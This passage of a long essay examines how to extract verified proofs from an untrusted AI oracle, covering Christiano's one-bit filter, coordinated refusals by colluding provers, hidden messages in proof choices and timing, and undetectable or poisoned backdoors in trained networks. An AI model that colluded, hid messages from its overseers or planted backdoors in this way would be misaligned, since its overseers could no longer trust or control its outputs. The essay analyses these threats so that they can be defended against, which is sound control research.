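3. When the ten minutes are up, the filter reports "found" or "not found" and discards whatever the prover sent.
4. People reward the prover if the report is "found" and punish it if the report is "not found".

Each query returns only one bit, but people can build a whole proof by making many queries. They first ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits long, and so on until a prover succeeds. To find the first bit, they ask for a proof of that length that starts with 0. If the filter returns "not found", the first bit is 1. They find each later bit the same way, keeping the bits already found.

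Suppose the shortest valid proofs of a theorem are 0110, 1010 and 1011. The checker asks four questions to learn that the shortest length is four bits, then four more to find 0110, the first of the three in alphabetical order (with 0 before 1). The prover therefore does not choose which proof the checker gets. The method takes two questions for each bit of the proof, and the checker's total work grows with the square of the proof's length, whereas trying every possible proof would take exponential time.

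Christiano's case that the provers would cooperate is short:

1. A prover can't make the filter report "found" without supplying a valid proof.
2. A prover that has no proof can't affect the report at all.
3. So the only way to cheat is to have a proof and withhold it.
4. A prover that withholds a proof receives the punishment, which it wants to avoid more than anything else.

For this scheme to work, people only have to see whether a proof arrived, not detect lies. Christiano therefore thought it better than asking for the shortest proof in plain English and threatening to punish a false answer.

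### Eighty questions for a trillion bits

At two questions per bit, a proof a trillion bits long would take two trillion questions, or about 38 million years if they were asked one after another at ten minutes each. Christiano sketched a faster method that takes about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours.

Finding the length of the shortest proof takes about 40 yes-or-no questions if that length is at most a trillion bits. People first ask whether there is a proof of at most half a trillion bits, then halve the remaining range with each question.

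The other 40 or so are used for random constraints. Each constraint applies to about half of the positions in the proof, chosen at random, and a coin toss decides whether the number of 1s in those positions must be even or odd. Any particular proof has a 50% chance of meeting the constraint, so each constraint rules out about half of the valid proofs and removes about one bit of the prover's choice. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ valid proofs, about 2⁹⁰ remain after ten constraints and about one remains after a hundred.

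People don't know how many valid proofs there are, so they prepare a long list of constraints and search for the largest k such that some proof satisfies the first k. Binary search works here too, because a proof that satisfies the first 80 constraints also satisfies the first 50.

At the end only one or two proofs remain. People adjust the constraints until exactly one is left, and the filter then lets the last prover's whole message through, because only one message can pass. This method produces a random valid proof, while the slower one produces the alphabetically first. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used the same idea in the 1980s to show that formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment are, in effect, as hard to solve as any others.

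### Provers that refuse together

A "found" answer is certain, but "not found" means only that a prover didn't supply a proof. Suppose the provers all want people to receive 1011 because of a message it contains. The two columns below show the questions about each bit when the provers cooperate and when they don't.

| Bit | Provers hand over every proof they have | Provers want 1011 |
|---|---|---|
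| First | Starts with 0? Found | Starts with 0? Not found (a refusal) |
| Second | Starts with 00? Not found | Starts with 10? Found |
| Third | Starts with 010? Not found | Starts with 100? Not found |
| Fourth | Is it 0110? Found | Is it 1010? Not found (a refusal) |
| Result | 0110 | 1011 |

Two refusals are enough to steer the result to 1011, which passes the checker because it is a valid proof. The same trick works on the faster method. If 2¹⁰⁰ proofs exist and the provers refuse every question that involves more than 60 constraints, about 2⁴⁰ proofs are left after 60, but people will conclude that only about one is. The last prover can then pick any of the 2⁴⁰.

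The two provers that refused are punished, and Christiano argued that no prover would accept this. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that provers in the same situation could predict one another and act together without contact. Each could reason that the others think as it does, so its own choice decides for all of them. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested treating all the provers as a single decision-maker. Splitting the question into single bits would then gain nothing, since people could just as well threaten one prover over one answer.

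Christiano at first maintained that a prover's own interest lies in handing over the proof, because by the time it has to choose, the others can do nothing to repay it. He conceded that this depends on what the provers want. A prover that wants as many paperclips as possible might accept destruction if its refusal helped a successor escape and make some. One that cares only about how soon the first paperclip appears would have no such reason. Christiano thought it should be far easier to give an AI system a simple goal of that kind than to give it good values. Even so, he couldn't rule out that an AI system would accept the punishment now because it trusted a later, escaped one to press its reward button many times.

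Christiano later saw a deeper fault in the argument, which he explained by comparing it to Newcomb's problem. There, a very reliable predictor lets you take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The contents are already fixed when you choose, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more, yet people who reason this way nearly always find the closed box empty. Christiano's claim that each prover gains by cooperating, whatever the others do, has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes, which he doesn't accept.

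The cryptographer Wei Dai later added that a prover might commit to the joint plan before looking for a proof, when it doesn't yet know whether it will be one of the few that suffer or one of the many that benefit. Christiano agreed and added a note to the post saying that his scheme "doesn't work at all."

The checking still works despite this objection, since any output is still a valid proof. But Christiano could no longer guarantee that the provers have no influence over which valid proof comes out. Whether real AI systems would sacrifice themselves for a joint plan is an open question, but copies of one model are the most likely to reason alike, and the scheme needs a fresh prover for every question. To rely on the incentive, people would have to prove something about how a capable system makes decisions, and Christiano acknowledged that nobody could.

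### Making "no" carry a proof

The two refusals in the table would achieve nothing if every "not found" also needed evidence. One commenter suggested in 2010 that the prover send its solution with a proof that no shorter one exists. The filter would check both and release only the solution. Another suggested asking only questions that have a unique answer.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, published in August 2022, develops this into two designs. The first, the NP-oracle, is the one-bit filter without the rewards and punishments. It can establish a "yes" answer but never a "no".

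The second design, the IP-oracle, replaces the checker with the randomised verifier of an interactive proof, which can become convinced that something does not exist. People can then ask for the first proof in alphabetical order among the shortest ones, and every step towards it has evidence:

1. The prover shows that no proof is shorter than four bits, and that one of four bits exists.
2. Asked whether one of them starts with 0, it must either supply 0110 or convince the program that there is none.
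3. Since 0110 exists, it can't do the second except by extraordinary luck. It can supply 0110 or fail to answer.

The same holds for the remaining bits, so the prover can only produce 0110 or nothing, and no number of colluding provers can produce 1011. The design assumes nothing about what the provers want, which is a large improvement on Christiano's.

Requiring the shortest proof gives the prover more work. After finding a proof of a million bits, it must also show that no shorter string is a proof, which is usually far harder. Christiano raised this objection to the 2010 suggestion. He expected a hundred clever people to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but very much doubted that they could show they had found the shortest proof. A program can check that a proof is the shortest by trying every shorter string, but another commenter put the practical limit at around 2⁷⁰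 strings, which covers proofs of about 70 bits. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* lists the prover's workload among the design's unsolved problems.

For long proofs, then, the IP-oracle is secure in theory but probably impossible to run. It is more promising when the claim that no valid answer comes earlier has structure that a prover can use. For example, the multipliers that certify a workshop's best plan let a verifier rule out infinitely many other plans with a few sums. When people need only the length of a shortest route, the prover has no choice among routes, because every shortest route has the same length.

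### Refusal and timing

Even a perfect IP-oracle can decline to answer, and people can't tell a refusal from a failure. The same is true of an oracle that reports only whether it has proved a given theorem, a design described on Arbital's page *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. According to a comment on that page, hiding the solution adds little if the AI system sometimes declines, because the system can cause trouble anyway. If the system always does its best, the comment adds, people can extract the solution bit by bit.

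How much a refusal can convey depends on what happens after it. In a run of 80 questions whose answers all carry evidence, if people carry on after each silence, there are 2⁸⁰ patterns of answers and silences, so the provers can convey up to 80 bits. If people stop at the first silence, the run can end in only 81 ways, which is about 6 bits. If a program asks all the questions and reveals only whether the run finished, the provers can convey one bit. The drawback of a strict rule is that a single honest failure ends the run.

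The harder case is a series of separate projects, where selective refusals could steer people towards the prover's own plan. Besides comparing several AI systems, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes that people commit in advance to which question they will ask after each possible result. The prover would still have a choice, since 20 questions allow more than a million patterns of success and failure. But the people who drew up the plan could examine where its branches lead before any prover runs, and drop those they would not want to follow. Researchers usually decide what to ask next by reading the last answer, which makes such a plan hard to write, and the essay concedes that it may be impossible for anything ambitious.

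Timing is easier to deal with. A prover that can reply at any millisecond within ten minutes has 600,000 moments to choose from, or about 19 bits. Christiano's fixed reporting time removes that choice, but every answer then takes as long as the slowest one permitted.

A computer also gives off heat and radio waves that depend on what it is computing. Christiano proposed closing this channel by running the prover under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data and get an encrypted result, without the key and without exposing the data. Craig Gentry had shown shortly before that this was possible. The prover, its message and the filter's test all stay encrypted, and people decrypt only one bit, which shows whether the message passed. An observer who could detect any outside effect of the prover's calculations would have a way to break the encryption.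 Christiano admitted that the known schemes were very inefficient, and that decrypting even one bit uses the secret key, which might leak. The encryption closes the side channels, but the prover can still affect the one bit by refusing to give a message that passes.

### Rewriting proofs into a standard form

Many people want to read the proof, and for them a single bit is a poor substitute. A trusted program can reduce the prover's choice by rewriting each accepted proof in a fixed way before anyone sees it. For the factors of 8051, it would put the smaller one first. For a Lean proof it could do more:

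1. Remove the comments and the layout, which carry no logical content.
2. Replace the names of lemmas and variables with numbers. (Lean's exported proof data, which separate checkers read, still contains the names.)
3. Delete lemmas that the proof never uses.
4. Put steps that could come in any order into alphabetical order.

The 100 interchangeable steps in the earlier example would then leave the prover no choice. Other choices are harder to remove. Logicians can rewrite many proofs without lemmas by copying out each lemma's proof wherever it is used. This removes the choice of lemmas but can make the proof too long to write out. If each of 50 lemmas uses the one before it twice, the first lemma's proof appears about 10¹⁵ times.

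Proofs that rest on different ideas stay different when rewritten in any practical standard form. For example, OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations and its Lean code differ in at least two of their estimates, and they would still differ after such a rewriting. Nobody has a good way to count the choices that remain, but a proof's length sets an upper limit, because a text of n bits can't convey more than n bits of information. People can therefore limit the prover's choice by refusing long proofs, though they will lose theorems that have no short proof. A standard form of 50,000 bits, or two or three pages of plain text, could still convey a lot of information.

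The method works worst for designs. A filter can discard the proof that a program meets its specification, but people need the program itself, and the prover decides every feature that the specification leaves open.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a prover knows how to relabel the points of one 100-point graph to turn it into another, and wants to show that the graphs are the same without revealing the relabelling.

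1. The prover shuffles the labels of the first graph and sends the result.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks how to turn the shuffled graph into either the first graph or the second.
3. The prover supplies that relabelling, and the verifier checks it.

If the graphs are the same, the prover can always answer. If they differ, the shuffled graph matches at most one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time. More rounds make successful cheating as unlikely as in the earlier test for different graphs. In each round the verifier sees only a random relabelling, which it could have generated itself.

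This protects the prover's secret from the verifier, but an oracle's users need protection from the prover. A hostile prover could choose each shuffle instead of making it at random. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to label 100 points, so each round could carry a hidden message of up to 525 bits. The zero-knowledge proof therefore has to come from a trusted program. The prover hands over an ordinary certificate, the program checks it and does the shuffling, and people publish the outcome. They learn no more than they would from a single bit, but outsiders can confirm that a valid certificate exists without trusting whoever ran the checker.

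Google did something similar in March 2026, though its concern was what readers might do with the circuits. Its researchers had found better ways for a future quantum computer to break the 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2026) claim that fewer than 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive operation) would be enough. They published a zero-knowledge proof of these figures but withheld the circuits. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they proved the figures because unsupported estimates can damage public confidence in a currency and so amount to an attack on it.

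Two weeks later, a security company published a proof that beat Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had no better circuit. It had exploited several faults in the memory handling and logic of Google's code to produce a valid-looking proof of a false claim. Google repaired the code, and its scientific results were unaffected. If Google had released the circuits, anyone could have counted the qubits and gates. Readers of a zero-knowledge proof have to rely on the code, and a fault in it is much harder to notice from the result.

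The circuits also didn't stay secret for long. Craig Gidney, a co-author, writes that the team didn't expect the secret to last the year, because elliptic-curve circuits use the same adders and multipliers as other circuits, so an improvement to one kind soon improves the others. According to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved in Two Months* (2026), others had publicly matched and improved on the circuits by the start of June.

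### What to release

| What leaves the system | What people gain | What the prover can still choose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, with the proof discarded | Knowledge that the theorem holds | Whether to supply a proof | Nobody can learn from the proof, and outsiders must trust the operators |
| The alphabetically first proof, with evidence for every "no" | A complete proof | Whether to let the run finish | The prover's work may be impossible |
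| A zero-knowledge proof made by a trusted program | Knowledge that outsiders can confirm | Whether to supply a proof | Faults in the code are hard to notice |
| The proof in a standard form | Most of the argument | Which ideas and lemmas to use | Nobody can measure how much choice is left |
| The whole proof | Everything, including the explanation | Anything the checker ignores | Readers are exposed to all of it |

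If operators discard the proof, nobody can run it through a better checker later. That is a serious loss given the faults that AI systems found in Lean's kernel in 2026. Operators could instead keep the proof in sealed storage that only checkers can read, and report one more bit whenever a new checker disagrees with the old ones.

AI companies now release whole proofs. OpenAI published the Lean code and the paper for its Navier–Stokes theorem, and Alpöge released all 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof. If the prover had one bit of free choice in each of those lines, it could hide about two megabytes, more than enough for a long novel. The companies have good reasons for openness, since mathematicians want to understand the arguments and independent groups could not have rechecked the Riemann proof if only one bit had been released. There is no public evidence that any AI system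 has hidden a message in a formal proof. But a search for one would be hard to design, because a prover with millions of free choices can hide a message in a pattern that looks like chance.

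## How a verified answer can still do harm

A true answer that carries no hidden message can still hurt people. The truth may be dangerous to release, or the answer may have harmful properties that the specification doesn't mention. People may also think a proof establishes more than it does. The checker works correctly in all these cases, so a better checker would not help.

### Truths that help attackers

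Some designs, like an input that proves a software flaw exists, are equally useful to attackers and defenders. A program that provably recovers the password to any encrypted file of a certain type works as well for a thief as for someone who has forgotten a password, because the specification includes no condition on who owns the file.

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the software flaws they find. According to Google Research, supporters of "no disclosure" think that publishing a flaw gives attackers instructions, while supporters of "full disclosure" think that people can protect themselves only against flaws they know about. Most researchers now compromise by telling the software's makers privately, giving them a deadline and then publishing.

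AI systems made this compromise harder to maintain in 2026. In the spring Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model's skill at finding flaws would help attackers as much as defenders. About 50 partner organisations got access, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. By 2 November Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 repairs.

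Anthropic publishes a cryptographic commitment for each finding it reports or plans to report, so anyone can later confirm that the published details match the original finding. The name of the affected project stays secret until the deadline passes.

Those deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that from January 2027 the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws, down from 90, and 45 days for others. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, but other models are now increasingly likely to find a flaw that one model can find. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the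 security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to eventually "burn out and give up".

Google's circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography were harder to handle, because replacing the cryptography behind a currency takes far longer than repairing a program. Google consulted the US government and released only its zero-knowledge proof, but outsiders soon matched the circuits. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains that the team's own earlier papers contained the main idea, and gives three reasons why he would expect such secrets to fail anyway:

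- Announcing a secret draws attention to it. The paper led directly to a public contest to find better circuits.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, because people no longer have to wonder whether they are wasting their time.
- The proof tells criminals whom to threaten.

He concludes that researchers should publish openly. His case is unusual because the team had already published so much, and a discovery further from anyone's earlier work might stay secret for longer. But his second reason is a serious problem for an oracle that must prove its answers, because it applies even if a filter releases only one bit. If people learn that a widely used system has a flaw, anyone with a comparable oracle knows what to ask it for.

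### Properties nobody specified

The workshop described earlier earns at most 10, by making 2 units of each of its products. Suppose it also has 500 litres of used solvent, and saves 0.001 on each litre it pours into the river instead of recycling. If people ask only for the most profitable plan, the answer is to make 2 units of each product and pour all 500 litres into the river, which earns 10.5. The multipliers 2, 1 and 0.001 certify that no plan earns more.

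A thorough search finds even a gain of 0.5, which a manager comparing a few familiar plans would hardly notice. The specification doesn't penalise pouring away another litre, so the plan that scores best pours away as much as the limit allows. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in 2014 that a system optimising a goal that depends on only some of the quantities it controls will often push the others to extreme values. Ordinary plans are safer partly because people consider few options and stay close to what they have done before.

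Even when people ask for any valid answer instead of the best one, the answer may be harmful. Christiano designed his filter so that no prover could choose which valid answer people received. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* he warned that this isn't enough if a typical valid answer is disastrous, and suggested that perhaps "almost all cancer cures also wipe out humanity".

If 99 per cent of the valid answers to a question are harmful, an answer drawn at random will be harmful 99 times in 100, even if every prover is honest. If only 1 per cent are harmful, people who use 100 answers drawn this way still have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful one. Taking the shortest valid answer may not help, because a simple answer can also be harmful. For example, bleach kills every cancer cell in a dish and is much simpler than most cancer drugs.

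Christiano's other example is a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but is also a destructive AI. People could rule out much of that danger with a safety policy like the one for packet filters, which limits what a program may read and write, regardless of what it computes. No comparable policy exists for a molecule inside the body. Nobody knows what share of valid answers is harmful for the questions people most want to ask, but that share is surely smaller for delivery routes than for drugs.

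### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

People can add a missing condition to a specification once they notice the problem, but with a trained network they may have no practical way to notice it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the network on past customers and finds it accurate, but the company has planted a back door. With a secret key, the company can work out a tiny change to any application, such as a few pence on the amount requested, that reverses the decision, so it could sell approvals.

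Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can do this in two ways. One works on any network and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that reverses the network's answer whenever certain digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest. If nobody can forge signatures, then nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original by asking it questions. (Someone who reads the network's internal numbers might still notice the extra component.)

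The other kind of back door stays hidden even from people who can read the whole network and its training data. It works on networks that use random Fourier features, which turn each input into many waves with randomly chosen frequencies. The network learns only how much weight to give each wave.

1. Each wave has the value cos(2πt), where t depends on the input and on that wave's frequencies.
2. The trainer follows the method exactly, but chooses the frequencies so that adding one secret list of numbers to the input shifts every t by about a half, ignoring whole numbers.
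3. This reverses the sign of each wave. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81.
4. The weighted total changes sign too, so "refuse" becomes "approve".

The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve Continuous Learning With Errors, which here means telling the rigged frequencies from honestly sampled ones. Such an algorithm could also be used to solve problems about high-dimensional grids of points that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer depends on a different unproved assumption.

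These results cover classifiers, and those on the stronger kind of back door cover only two simple training methods, so they do not show that anyone can hide an equally undetectable back door in a large language model. They do show that a network can pass both accuracy tests and a full inspection while somebody else controls it.

Undetectable back doors also limit what a prover can certify. Suppose a training method always produced networks that no small change to an input could fool. If a trainer using that method could plant an undetectable back door, no efficient prover could routinely find proofs that the honest networks are safe. Such a prover could be used to detect the back door, because a sound checker would never accept a proof for a network that has one.

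A trainer can avoid this limit by proving how it trained the network. The bank could supply the random numbers and require an interactive proof that the trainer used them in an agreed training method. This takes the trainer considerably more work than training alone, and it helps only if the bank already knows which method it wants. Simpler defences are less reliable. Back doors based on signatures can survive further training, and adding noise to the inputs works only if people know roughly how large the secret changes are.

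### Removing a back door without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) looks for a way to remove hidden faults from neural networks without having to detect them, and without harming networks that have none. It starts from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but somebody has made it give a wrong answer for 27 + 58. The user picks a random number, say 41, and asks three other questions:

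1. 27 + 41, which gives 68.
2. 58 − 41, which gives 17.
3. 68 + 17, which gives 85, the right answer to 27 + 58.

The program is almost never asked the question it was rigged to get wrong. If it also fails on a random 15 per cent of all questions, the three answers are all correct about 61 per cent of the time, and taking a majority vote over the results from many random numbers makes an error very unlikely.

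This works because addition has a simple structure that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods remove back doors when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules. They assume nothing about the network except what users can verify for themselves. But they describe their results as preliminary, and nobody has shown that loan decisions or ordinary language have such a structure.

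Attackers can also plant a back door by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method can't give an attacker the same protection. If training on labelled examples can teach a network a secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the training and recover the rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no back door was both effective and impossible to recover.

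The defender first needs examples that trigger the back door, which may be hard to get. The proof also doesn't cover the 2022 constructions, where the secret enters through the random numbers or the network's design. Taking only training data from an untrusted oracle, and training the network with a familiar method and one's own random numbers, is therefore safer than accepting a finished network.

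### Credit that the proof has not earned

According to Symbolic Software (2026), Google's zero-knowledge proof establishes only that Google had a circuit of the stated size that correctly added points on an elliptic curve for 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. This is strong evidence that the circuit performs this one step reliably, since a circuit that failed on 1 per cent of inputs would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ of passing that many random tests.

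Google also estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the whole attack in a few minutes. The proof doesn't cover the assumptions about future hardware behind that estimate, or when such a machine will exist. Yet on the day of the announcement, Okoth (2026), in *Google Builds a Quantum Attack on Crypto Encryption, But Won't Publish It*, told readers that the affected blockchains "face a ticking clock before 2029". In Google's announcement, 2029 is the target date for moving to new cryptography. Gidney puts the chance that such computers will exist within years at somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent.

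Statistics about checking can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. They reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws, and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious, so the figure may not hold for the rest. The 94.2 per cent also includes real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted about 1,654 duplicates. It also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a separate Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. Anthropic considers the number of repairs a more reliable but slower measure.

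The greatest danger comes when people build a plan on a proved result. If a plan has six steps that must all work, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, the plan succeeds 53 per cent of the time. A proof that one step is certain to work raises this only to 59 per cent, but people may then describe the whole plan as proved.

A hostile oracle could exploit this if it also proposed the theorems, as Bob warns in Yudkowsky's dialogue. One trap he has in mind is "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. The oracle might recommend a framework for designing AI and correctly prove that any system built on it always chooses the action with the highest expected value. This theorem doesn't show that the framework is safe, because someone could promise the system 10²⁰ units of whatever it values in return for obedience. Even if the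 system gives the promise only a one in a trillion chance of being true, obeying is worth 10⁸ units on average, so it may obey.

An oracle can do harm without setting a trap. If it proposes only theorems that make one line of research look promising, researchers may neglect other lines, even though everything it told them is true.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | Dangerous truths | Unspecified properties | Misplaced credit |
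|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions that people choose | Helps only if people decline to ask | Helps, because the answer has fewer properties | Helps, because the oracle can't propose theorems |
| Review before release | Helps most, because reviewers decide who learns what | Catches only what reviewers can recognise | Helps if reviewers state what the proof covers |
| Proofs that unwanted behaviour is absent | No help | Helps with behaviour that people can define | May make it worse |

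A request for a drug leaves almost everything about the drug unspecified, and narrowing the request enough to make it safe may remove most of its value. Even a question as narrow as "Does this program have a flaw?" can have a true answer that is dangerous to reveal.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives a working example of review. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic labels findings that came from AI and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of findings. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator. Reviewers like these can keep a dangerous finding from the wrong people for a while, but they couldn't find a back door that no efficient test detects.

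People could require a proof that the workshop's plan pours nothing into the river. The best plan would earn 10 again, and the search would then push the next unmentioned quantity, perhaps overtime or noise, to its limit. The proof may also make the plan look safer than it is.

Another way to avoid extreme answers is to search less hard. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the plans that people might plausibly have made. If one in 100,000 of all the plausible plans is disastrous, at most one in 1,000 of the best 1 per cent can be, even if every disastrous plan is among them. This guarantee requires a trusted source of plausible plans, which exists for planning deliveries but not for designing a molecule that no person could have designed.

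## When answers outgrow the capacity to check them

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes a few seconds, and so does understanding the claim. For larger answers, checking and understanding can take very different amounts of time. An accepted answer requires four kinds of effort, and each grows for a different reason.

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Machine time to check the proof | The length of the proof and the calculations in it |
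| Human time to audit the statement | The number of new definitions in it |
| Human time to understand the proof | The number of unfamiliar ideas and the quality of the explanation |
| Human time to act on the answer | The amount of existing work that the answer affects |

Buying more computers reduces only the machine time.

### Proofs of 200 terabytes and more

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². They wrote the problem as a logical formula with a variable for each number and two constraints for each triple, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. There is a colouring that works for the numbers up to 7,824, and they used a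 SAT solver to prove that none works up to 7,825.

They split the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processor cores solved in about two days. The trace of the solver's reasoning filled almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 2,000 characters a minute without stopping would need about 190,000 years to read it.

Heule and his colleagues checked the whole trace with a program, then published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the problem. Anyone can rebuild the trace from this file by running a solver on each case again. The compressed file saves storage, but rebuilding and checking the trace take about 30,000 hours of processor time, nearly as much as the original computation.

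In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe and two colleagues stated the problem in Coq, proved that the formula expresses it, and confirmed the result with a checker that they had also proved correct.

The same year Heule used this method on a problem about sums. The Schur number for k colours is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers from 1 to n so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour. (The numbers a and b may be equal.) With two colours, you can work it out by hand:

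1. Colour 1 red. Then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2.
2. Now 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4.
3. So 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4.
4. The number 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

The Schur number for two colours is therefore 4. For five colours it is 160, and Heule's proof that no colouring reaches 161 takes up two petabytes, ten times as much as the proof about triples. He certified it with a formally verified checker.

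Both theorems take only a sentence or two to state, so people can audit the statements in minutes. Nobody learns from the traces why the limits are 7,824 and 160, except that every case beyond them fails. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer. But when checking a proof takes nearly as much computing as finding it, people need computers almost as powerful as the prover's. A much larger prover could supply a valid proof that nobody else has the computing power to check.

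### What a formal proof costs to write

Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising a textbook page took 40 hours. Starting from that estimate, Cook concluded that the cost of formalisation had fallen by four orders of magnitude.

That conclusion depends on two weak steps. Without his assumption that a research page takes 20 times as long as a textbook page, the human total for the Navier–Stokes paper falls from 132,800 hours to 6,640, and its ratio to GPT-6 Astra's 17 hours falls from about 7,800 to about 390. He also compared one person's working hours with hours on the clock. If 100 copies of Astra worked at once, for example, they spent 1,700 hours between them, about a quarter of the smaller human total. (An hour of a model's time may of course cost far less than an hour of an expert's.)

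Prices for small proofs are easier to interpret. Yao and colleagues paid about 42 cents for each short program they verified. Cook has used AI systems to write formal proofs that check his blog posts, so those proofs were presumably inexpensive too.

Reducing the work a proof takes doesn't make it easier to audit the statement being proved. Lean users had to read Meta's translated textbooks to find out how little of the translations was faithful.

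Even a careful audit may leave people arguing about what a proof has settled. After five physicists compared OpenAI's Lean code for Yang–Mills theory with the claims about it, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem doesn't settle even the first half of the prize problem. Under the official description, proving that some limiting theory exists doesn't count unless the proof also establishes the theory's properties, and Woit argues that OpenAI's proof doesn't establish them. Both the audit and the objection can be correct, because the physicists checked the code against the claims, while Woit disputes whether the claimed result answers the prize problem. Woit is a fierce critic of OpenAI, but anyone can read the official description he cites.

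### Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper

Mathematicians accepted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem quickly but have struggled to learn from the paper. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), few doubted the result because the Lean code had compiled as expected. Compiling doesn't establish that the code follows the paper. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the AlphaEvolve study of 67 mathematical problems, complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

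Tristan Buckmaster, a rival in the race to solve the problem, called it "a terribly written paper". He admitted that he had rushed out his own AI-assisted results and that they weren't very well written either.

Mathematicians have also struggled to check proofs written by people. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted three papers, totaling fewer than 70 pages, that proved the Poincaré conjecture, and other mathematicians needed about three years to write out the full argument. Perelman gave lectures and answered questions. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is still unreleased, so outsiders can't ask it about the proof.

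On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint statement on AI. Tao (2026), a signatory, invited others to add their names. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their central claim, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians set students problems mainly to develop their skills, and it takes time to spread ideas through talks, conversations and careful writing. El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos* adds that the medallists feared that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

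The strictest filters for a hostile oracle release this kind of claim, a single bit indicating whether a theorem has a proof. By the medallists' standard, the safest oracle would be the least useful to mathematics. The bit is still useful to an engineer who needs to know whether a machine will settle, or to a mathematician who needs a result only as a step in another proof.

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, has found one of OpenAI's other proofs useful in this way. It covers a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and spared him several technical difficulties. But according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises an interview in the Financial Times, nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim wasn't sure that anyone understood it. If it contains an error, any work that relies on it could be wrong too.

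### 722 manuscripts at once

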